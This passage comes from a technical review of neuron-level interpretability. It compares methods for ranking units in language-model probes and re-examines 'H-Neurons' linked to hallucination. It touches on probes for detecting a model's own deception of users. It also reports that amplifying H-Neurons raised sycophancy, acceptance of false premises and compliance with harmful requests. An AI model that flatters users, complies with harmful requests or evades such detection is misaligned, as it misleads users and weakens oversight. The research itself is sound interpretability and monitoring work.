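The main reason was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons.

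Two neurons can represent five concepts in this way, as in an illustration from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. If the five directions are 72 degrees apart, the neurons' activations are:

| Concept present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

When only one concept is present, the two activations identify it. If concepts 2 and 5 occur together, their activations add up to 0.62 and 0, which looks like a weak version of concept 1. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

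If the five concepts are equally common, a least-squares probe for concept 2 gives neuron B about three times the weight of neuron A. Neuron B detects concept 2 better than neuron A does, but it also responds to concept 3. An auditor who reads the texts that activate neuron B would find two unrelated topics and might conclude that the concepts are connected.

Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo this mixing by finding the five directions and giving each its own number. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted such learned features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Learned features do not depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream, because if the axes are rotated, the autoencoder's parameters can be rotated to match. A researcher can then train a probe on the features.

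However, the features belong to a second network that only approximates the first. Arora and colleagues note that the autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret, that it can split one concept over several features, and that a general feature can fail to fire when a more specific one fires instead. Splitting is a particular problem for a weight ranking because the weight of a single concept can be divided among the new units.

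### How many neurons does one behaviour need?

Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers had abandoned neurons too early. They counted how many units it takes to reproduce a single behaviour, subject-verb agreement, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model shows this behaviour when it continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Their measure m was the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

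They used 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types to score the units. In simplified form, a unit's score is

(activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × (change in m per unit of activation)

They kept the k units with the highest scores, replaced all other activations with their averages, and ran the model on 40 new pairs. A ratio they call faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains:

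faithfulness = (m with only the k units − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none)

A value of 1 means that the selected units fully reproduce the behaviour. They also computed the ratio after ablating only the selected units. A value near 0 then means that the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour without them, which is evidence that the model uses these units and also bears on whether they are unique.

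The sets were about 100 times smaller with MLP neurons as units than with the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. This is good evidence that the choice of axes matters, since both kinds of unit describe the same block. The team attributes the difference to the privileged basis.

With the first scoring method, neurons still did somewhat worse than learned features. A second method treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplication when calculating how m responds to a unit. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both ratios, and the gap to learned features closed. That count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The result also depends partly on the scoring method, and it comes from subject-verb agreement, which is a simple grammatical task.

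In a second test, the team traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used the scores to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. All of these rankings came from estimates of each neuron's effect on the output, not from probe weights, and the interventions then tested those estimates.

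### The case that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. It treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 points for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

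Cammarata's case against superposition comes mainly from image models. In a well-known circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata now considers that interpretation an error because no later neuron uses the combination. In InceptionV1, an old image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100%. Smaller versions of the improved model had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated concepts.

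The estimate for language models is less certain because it comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata says the number also depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata regards these as offshoots of one job, but an auditor who sees only the final neuron may disagree.

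In November, Tigges and colleagues reported measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Most neurons had a single function or a clearly dominant one.

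Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that only gets the topic right may pass. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

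These findings cause problems for probe coefficients even if neurons are as readable as Goodfire's researchers think. A coefficient multiplies weak and strong activations alike. When a researcher averages a neuron's activations over a 200-token text, a single activation of 10 raises the average by 0.05, as does an increase of 0.05 in weak activations at every token. The probe may therefore give a neuron a large weight because of weak activations that the model hardly uses and the neuron's description does not cover. Taking each neuron's maximum activation instead of its average, as Behrouzi and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

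A coefficient also treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as opposite ends of one scale. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 on false alibis, −2 on false product claims, and 0 on honest texts. If the two kinds of lies are equally common, the neuron's correlation with the deception label is zero, and a probe with only this neuron gives it a coefficient of zero, even though the neuron is active only on lies. Entering the positive and negative parts of the activation as separate inputs would fix this.

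### What a neuron writes

Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program in November 2026 cover both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone.

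The J-lens is a way to find out what a neuron writes. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the underlying measurement, which involves nudging the residual stream at a given layer, recording how the final layer responds, and averaging the response over many prompts. Converting this average into token scores shows which words a neuron's output vector makes more likely.

By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. The figure counts only concepts written at the same time, so a neuron that writes different things on different occasions would not raise it. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still distributed across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although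 these generally represented related concepts.

A description of a neuron's output matters for interpreting the weight a probe gives it. For example, a probe that separates religious texts from others might give the "John" neuron a large positive weight if the training data contain many passages about the Gospels. That weight would be correct for those data, but it would be a mistake to call the neuron a religion neuron.

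### The reply on sparsity

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning they have no router and use the whole MLP for every token. The study capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

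In all four dense families, the share of neurons the model needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, Google's open models, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
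| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study also recalculated the share of active neurons kept in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it processes every token. Including that expert in the count raises the share their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share to 12% with the same loss.

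The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons' strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

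These results weaken the claim that language models are sparse in general, but they do not refute Cammarata's estimate, because a model could use 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had one clear function. They also do not contradict Arora and colleagues' count of 200 neurons, which was for one grammatical choice, whereas loss covers everything the model predicts. For an auditor, the count mostly shows that a list of fifty neurons can cover only a small part of the computation.

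Another objection is that a neuron's description depends on the texts used to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research was supposed to help anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside a model's training data. A description can fit ordinary text well but miss a function that appears only rarely. Tigges and colleagues themselves found a Colorado neuron with a rare function related to tornadoes. If a neuron had a rare function in deceptive answers, an auditor would need deceptive answers in the sample to find it.

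### Choosing neurons without probe weights

If neurons are readable, a researcher can look for relevant ones directly. In the second Fellows post, Shone and Dunlap collected the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the tokens its output promotes according to the J-lens. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then used this information to pick the neurons that matched a concept, without labelled examples. The researchers used the chosen neurons' activations to detect harmful text in open models.

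The neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity searches, which suggests that they capture more than the presence of certain words. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the reason is harder to determine. Labels let a classifier find relevant neurons that the descriptions miss, weight each neuron by its usefulness, and use suppressors to cancel noise. Training a probe on only the chosen neurons would help separate these advantages, because any remaining gap would come from neurons that the search left out.

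Selecting neurons this way avoids several problems with coefficients. Each neuron is compared with the concept separately, so having near-copies does not affect whether it is selected. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten does not change which passages activate it most. A neuron that tracks only answer length should not be selected as a deception neuron, even if it would improve a probe's predictions.

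However, a search of neuron descriptions for "deception" may find neurons that respond to stories about liars, because those passages match the word. It may miss neurons that are active while the model itself deceives a user, if their descriptions never mention deception. Probes have an advantage here because they can use labelled examples of the model's own deception, which would help find these neurons.

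### What readable neurons would and would not repair

An auditor who can interpret every unit on a probe's list can catch some of its errors. If a suppressor on the list is described as "long answers", the auditor can recognise that it probably doesn't represent deception. A residual-stream coordinate may have no recognisable meaning for the auditor to check.

A reader cannot tell from the list which neurons are missing. If ten identical neurons all had the clear description "deceptive answers", a ridge or lasso penalty could keep most of them off the list. Redundancy may well be common among readable neurons, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many related neurons before the model got a fact wrong. This redundancy leads to collinearity only if the neurons fire on the same texts.

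There may also be no neuron that specifically represents deception. A model could represent it through a combination of neurons that each clearly represent another topic, such as secrecy, persuasion or the user's beliefs. A probe could detect that combination, and its largest weights would correspond to some of those neurons.

A neuron's coefficient in a probe trained on unstandardised activations also depends on the scale of those activations, however clear the neuron's description is.

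## Tests of weight rankings on grammar and other labelled concepts

Grammar is convenient for testing rankings of units because annotated text in dozens of languages marks each word's part of speech, number or tense, so researchers can repeat the same comparison many times. Most of these tests date from 2018 to 2023 and used models much smaller than today's, but they remain the most controlled comparisons of probe weights with other rankings.

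### The best case for weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, made the case for ranking by weight. They studied recurrent networks that translated text or predicted the next word. The translation models had about 2,000 units each. The researchers trained an elastic-net probe to predict each word's grammatical tag, and then ranked the units:

1. For each tag, sort the units by absolute weight.
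2. Take units from the top until they account for a small share of that tag's total absolute weight.
3. Merge the lists for all tags, raise the share a little, and add the new units to the end of the ranking. Repeat until every unit has a place.

Some of the top units were easy to interpret. One responded to the names of months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words. To test the whole ranking, the researchers kept only the top or bottom units and set all others to zero in the finished probe. They then trained a new probe on only the units they had kept. The table gives the accuracy for English parts of speech in a translation model. Accuracy with all units was 93.5%.

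| Units kept | Others set to zero | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The gaps in the middle column are not decisive, because the probe that produced the ranking also produced the scores. Units with small weights contribute little to that probe's output, so zeroing them changes few predictions even if they contain a lot of information. Training a new probe is a fairer test. It reduced the gap between the top and bottom 10% from 54 points to 8.5, so the low-ranked units evidently contain much of the same information. The gap stayed larger in the models that predicted the next word, where the two scores for German parts of speech were 87.2% and 41.7%.

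A probe can also reach high accuracy using units that merely identify words, because giving every word its most frequent tag is right 91.6% of the time. Accuracy was little help in choosing the penalty. It fell only from 94.0% with no penalty to 93.4% with the penalty that Dalvi and colleagues chose, although they note that the penalty directly controls the ranking.

They also ablated units in the translation model itself. For comparison, they trained three versions of the model on different data and ranked each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another version. Zeroing the top 50 units in this cross-model ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Ablating units in order of probe weight lowered quality less than ablating from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than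 ablating from the bottom.

This is weak evidence about whether the model uses the units for grammar, because BLEU scores the whole translation and a unit could control tense but affect little else. More specific evidence comes from preliminary experiments in which the team could switch the output between present and past tense by changing tense units.

### Three rankings of the same units

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that probe weights were a poor guide to which units matter because they are sensitive to collinearity, variance and regularisation. They preferred to choose units by how well a probe performs with them. A greedy search would find the best single unit, then the unit that helps most in combination with it, and so on. Choosing 50 of 768 units this way would require training about 38,000 probes.

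Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of an attribute, such as past tense, it models the activations x as a multivariate normal distribution with mean μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

P(v | x) ∝ P(v) × N(x; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

To get the probe for a subset of units, one only has to delete the other units' entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ. In tests on 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 units in BERT's final layer captured most of the information about a typical attribute. The probe assumes normality, and it underestimates how informative a unit is when that assumption fails for the unit.

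Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the weight ranking and this greedy Gaussian ranking with a simpler one that uses no probe. For an attribute with two values, a unit's score is

|mean activation for value 1 − mean activation for value 0|

When a label has more than two values, they add up the differences in class means over all pairs of values. For a 0/1 label, the difference in class means equals the unit's covariance with the label divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples labelled 1. The divisor is the same for every unit, so this method ranks units by covariance, as Haufe and colleagues' correction does for a least-squares probe. The ranking favours units with large activations.

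The three-unit example from the section on importance measures shows how the methods differ. Units A and B are near-copies that each correlate 0.5 with the label, and unit C, which is unrelated to A and B, correlates 0.4 with it. For this comparison, the labels are equally common and the greedy method chooses units by explained variance.

| Ranking | Order of the units |
|---|---|
| Least-squares weights | C (0.40), then A and B (0.26 each) |
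| Greedy selection | A or B (0.25), then C (adds 0.16), then the other of the pair (adds 0.013) |
| Difference in class means | A and B (1.0 each), then C (0.8) |

Greedy selection gives the best short list for detection, because it picks one of the two near-copies and then picks units that add new information. An auditor looking for every unit that encodes the label would do better with class means, which rank both copies at the top.

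### How a good classifier hides a bad ranking

Earlier studies had judged a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov call this the first pitfall, because accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the units it receives. To separate the two effects, they tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. They also tested each ranking in reverse order, along with a random ranking. The comparison covered 156 configurations across nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers of multilingual BERT.

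In almost half of the configurations, each ranking did better than random order, and random order did better than the reversed rankings. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier with random units, or even with those ranked lowest, was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own top units. In other configurations, the linear classifier with random or lowest-ranked units was more accurate than the Gaussian classifier with its own top units. Anyone who compared only the two complete methods would have wrongly attributed the more accurate method's advantage to its ranking.

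Memorisation explains part of this. The researchers also gave each distinct word a random label and trained the classifiers to predict it, which requires remembering the words. The Gaussian classifier did better at this, relative to its accuracy on the real task. Remembering words helps with parts of speech because a few pronouns and determiners make up many of the examples.

With the classifier held fixed, the linear classifier was more accurate on small sets of units when they were chosen by the Gaussian ranking than by its own weights. The weight ranking did better on larger sets, and class means usually did worse than both. This fits the worked example, in which greedy selection avoids choosing copies. The results are still poor for the weight ranking, because auditors mostly want short lists.

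The Gaussian method was unreliable for large sets of units. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that the method's estimates of information could fall as units were added, even though adding units can never reduce the information in a set. It also found that newer probes did far better with many units.

All these tests concern detection. They also used residual-stream coordinates, so rotating the axes would change every list.

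### Does agreement between rankings make them valid?

Fan and colleagues looked for a way to judge ranking methods without using a classifier. They reasoned that units chosen by many different methods are more likely to be informative, so they scored each method by how much its top units overlapped with those of the others. They compared class means, the Gaussian method, lasso, ridge, the elastic net and a threshold method, which measures how often a unit's strong activations coincide with the concept.

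The paper's headline finding, that methods share over 60% of their top units, holds only for some pairs. In BERT, class means and the elastic net shared up to 66%, and the elastic net and lasso up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking shared little with any of them.

The table compares two of their results for parts of speech in BERT. Overlap is the average Jaccard overlap with the other methods, and accuracy is that of a new linear classifier using 30 chosen units.

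| Ranking | Accuracy | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 95% | 0.18 |
| Lasso weights | 93% | 0.24 |
| Class means | 92% | 0.27 |
| Threshold method | 91% | 0.16 |
| Random units | 81% | 0.02 |

Ridge has the highest accuracy but agrees less with other methods than lasso and class means do. Neither measure is enough to show which ranking is best. Fan and colleagues point out that the accuracy test may favour rankings that come from a linear classifier. The overlap score is higher for methods that resemble the others in the comparison, so, as Fan and colleagues also acknowledge, similar methods could form a "lobby" that outscores a better one. Lasso and the elastic net are obvious candidates, since both use an L1 penalty.

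Some of the agreement with class means follows from the mathematics. As a lasso penalty is relaxed from a level that sets every weight to zero, the first unit to get a nonzero weight is the one whose activation has the largest covariance with the label. This is also the unit with the largest difference in class means. The same holds for logistic probes. A strongly penalised lasso probe and the class-means ranking will therefore tend to rank the same units first, regardless of how the language model works.

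Every method is also trained on the same activations and labels. If nouns in the dataset are longer than other words, a unit that tracks word length can appear on all the lists. When the methods agree on a unit, its place is less likely to be an artifact of one method, but it could still be an artifact of the dataset.

Two lists that share less than a third of their units can both classify new words with over 90% accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence that a list is the only one that works. In BERT's last layer, lasso and the elastic net agreed less with the consensus than they did in the middle layers, while the agreement for class means hardly changed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to stronger correlations between units in the last layer, which would make lasso's choice among near-identical units less predictable.

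### Choosing a handful of MLP neurons

Gurnee and colleagues moved the comparison to MLP neurons, whose axes are less arbitrary than those of the residual stream. They tested over 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five ways of choosing k neurons:

- the difference in class means
- mutual information with the label, which also detects nonlinear relations
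- the absolute weights of an L1 probe
- adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, trains a new probe on those, and repeats this with fewer neurons each time
- optimal sparse probing, an algorithm that provably finds the best set of k neurons when k is small

They then trained a new logistic regression on the neurons each method chose and tested it on new data. Using the same kind of classifier for every selection avoids Antverg and Belinkov's first pitfall.

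Adaptive thresholding also uses weights, but refitting can undo some of the dilution among copies. In the earlier ridge example, ten copies that each correlate 0.5 with the label get weights of 0.045, while a lone unit that correlates 0.2 gets 0.10. Suppose we repeatedly remove the unit with the smallest weight and refit. With n copies left, each has a weight of 0.5 / (n + 1), which rises as copies are removed. At three copies it is 0.125, more than the lone unit's 0.10. The last unit left is one of the copies, which is correct if the goal is to find the unit that predicts best alone.

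For speed, both adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing first keep only the neurons with the largest differences in class means. This step should remove most suppressors, because a suppressor's average activation is the same in both classes. The proof of optimality covers only the neurons that pass this filter.

MLP neurons appear to have been a sound choice. In a test on compound words such as "social security", the 50 best single neurons predicted the label better than the 50 best coordinates after a random change of axes.

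Even a neuron that detects a label almost perfectly may not be specific to it. Many neurons distinguished a compound word from its parts almost without error in the probe's dataset, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 means no missed titles and no false alarms, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which barely affected the score because they were rare among the test's negative examples. A similar problem could go unnoticed in a deception dataset with few examples of, say, fiction or sarcasm.

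Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. Finding them requires removing the chosen neurons and fitting the probe again, which also tests whether the chosen set is unique.

### Learned features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether class means work better on learned features, which researchers build to separate concepts. They used 113 yes/no classification tasks, mainly with the open model Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences in class means, trained an L1 probe on them, and compared it with standard classifiers on the model's ordinary activations, such as an L2 logistic regression.

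The feature probes beat the standard ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. The results were similar with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where a small set of meaningful features might have been expected to help. Taking each feature's maximum over the text raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could also combine information from several tokens. The study did not compare ways of ranking features, such as by weights or by class means. Its results suggest that switching to learned features does not easily fix unreliable probes.

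The results for individual features are the most useful for interpreting rankings. The researchers measured these features with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

- A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. It did not fire on the French phrase at all.
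- A feature with an AUC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text fired mainly on punctuation. In this dataset, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.
- A feature that fired on strings of numbers had an AUC of 0.78 for headlines from the Obama administration.

The punctuation feature was among the three with the largest differences in class means, so ranking features by that difference is as vulnerable to accidental patterns in the dataset as ranking them by probe weight. The ranking correctly shows which features vary with the label, and in this dataset punctuation did. An ordinary probe also responded strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text, so they could have found the flaw without learned features, though the features' descriptions made it easier.

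Readable descriptions helped less with poor generalisation. On three tasks where feature probes did badly on altered data, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on two of the tasks by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the probes had lost. They concluded that the main problem was features that stopped working on the altered data, like the "living room" one.

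### Moving the units

None of these accuracy tests can show that a model uses the units. Antverg and Belinkov's second pitfall is confusing the information a model encodes with the information it uses, which they tested by changing activations in multilingual BERT. The model received whole sentences and normally reproduced each word. An intervention succeeded if the model instead produced another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "slept" for "sleeps".

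Ablation was almost uninformative. Setting about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in later layers, didn't affect the output. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words or punctuation, and the order of ablation made no clear difference. This doesn't show that the ablated units are unused, because the remaining ones may well contain the same information.

They then tried moving the units instead. To change an attribute from value z to value z′, they added to each selected unit j

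αⱼ × (mean of unit j for z′ − mean of unit j for z)

The factor αⱼ is 8 for the top-ranked unit and falls towards 0 for the lowest. The number of moved units was increased until the success rate levelled off. The table gives that rate for layer 12, with the number of moved units in brackets.

| Attribute | Probe weights | Gaussian | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
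| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had produced the best short lists of units for detection, did worst on three of the four attributes. Ranking by class means usually did best, often with fewer units, but the units it selected were not specific to the attribute. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving 50 units changed only the gender in 37% of cases and caused errors in 49%.

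The advantage of class means was smaller when Antverg and Belinkov repeated the test on XLM-R, another multilingual model, and on separate English, Spanish and French models. Each row below covers 24 combinations of attribute and layer.

| Model | Class means higher | Weights higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 8 | 3 |

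For English tense, weights had the higher success rate in all nine comparisons, though usually with more units. The difference was large in layer 7 of XLM-R, at 34% against 9%.

The intervention probably favours the class-means ranking. It moves each unit in proportion to its difference in class means, and the class-means ranking selects the units with the largest differences. For an attribute with two values, this list would move the activations at least as far in total as any other list of the same length. A suppressor with a large weight but no difference in class means would not move at all, so the test could never show that the model uses it. Some of the gap may reflect how far the units moved rather than how much the model relies on them. A fairer comparison would move the units in each list by the same total distance.

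Because of this handicap, the results for English tense are stronger evidence for weights than their mostly small margins suggest. They also show that no ranking is best for every attribute. For all the rankings, though, a factor of up to 8 pushes activations far outside their normal range. Success therefore shows that the units can change the output, but not that the model relies on them when it processes ordinary text.

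Gurnee and colleagues obtained more direct evidence of use by ablating single MLP neurons that fired almost only on French text or on one programming language. In their smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model may spread the same information over more neurons, in which case a neuron could top a ranking for French even though other neurons could make up for its loss.

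## Hallucination neurons and their re-examination

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating (giving a plausible but false answer). They called these H-Neurons and concluded from interventions that they also influence the model's behaviour. Other researchers have since repeated the work, some of them on the same model. With their results, readers can judge detection, uniqueness, encoding and use separately for this well-known set of neurons.

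### How the probe selects H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues took questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had the model answer each one ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a name.

They measured each neuron's contribution with a metric called CETT. For neuron j at one token it is

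CETTⱼ = |hⱼ| × ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖m‖

where hⱼ is the neuron's activation, vⱼ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, m is the output of the whole MLP layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron with an activation of −2 and an output vector of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 20, has a CETT of 0.05.

CETT removes the arbitrary part of a neuron's scale, because it includes the length of the output vector. But CETT values still vary more across answers for some neurons than for others, and without standardising, an L1 penalty favours the neurons that vary more. CETT also discards the sign of the activation, so it cannot distinguish positive activations from negative ones. All neurons in a layer share the same denominator, so their CETT values rise together whenever the layer's output shrinks. This adds correlation between neurons even if their activations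 are unrelated.

Each answer gave two training examples, one with CETT averaged over the answer tokens and one with CETT averaged over all other tokens. Only the answer-token examples from false answers were positive. The rest were negative, which was meant to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to general syntax.

This labelling can select neurons that carry no information about truth. For example, a neuron might be active on answer tokens, whether or not the answer is true, and inactive on all other tokens. With equal numbers of the four kinds of example, it is active in all the positive examples and a third of the negative ones, so its activity has a correlation of 0.58 with the label. The probe can give it a positive weight because it helps separate answer tokens from other tokens.

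Gao and colleagues then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty and defined the neurons with positive weights as H-Neurons. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. The number of H-Neurons therefore depends partly on how much suppressing them lowers the model's TriviaQA accuracy.

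### Accuracy in six models

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested these and the H-Neuron probes on general questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that does not exist. The test sets contained equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table gives the accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

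| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
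| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where they did worse than both random neurons and chance. Only about nine H-Neurons are listed for that model.

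Nine random neurons are a weak baseline because they are chosen without labels. Gao and colleagues also note in their code documentation that a probe with an L2 penalty is typically 1–3% more accurate than the L1 probe. They recommend L2 for anyone who needs only a detector and does not need a list of neurons.

### What happened when they scaled the neurons

To test whether the neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model wrote its answers. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, followed misleading information in the prompt, or gave up a correct answer when the user expressed doubt. These rates generally rose with the factor, as did compliance with harmful requests. The three smaller models reacted more strongly on average than the three larger ones. The trend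 was not always steady, and in Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy first rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues concluded that H-Neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so means saying something untrue. On this view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it will give one.

The original study compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but not for scaling, so its results alone don't rule out that tripling the activations of any neurons would have a similar effect. Hugo Nguyen added this control in an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B. Amplifying the H-Neurons made the model follow misleading information 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. This is good evidence that the neurons can affect compliance, though the effect was limited, with only about 14% of the benchmark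 responses changing. *Current results*, Nguyen's page on the replication, describes the effect as closer to following the prompt's content, along with changes in answer format, than to "a clean obedience dial".

### Five checks on a list of neurons

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for such lists in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* and applied it to H-Neurons. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Their protocol has five diagnostics:

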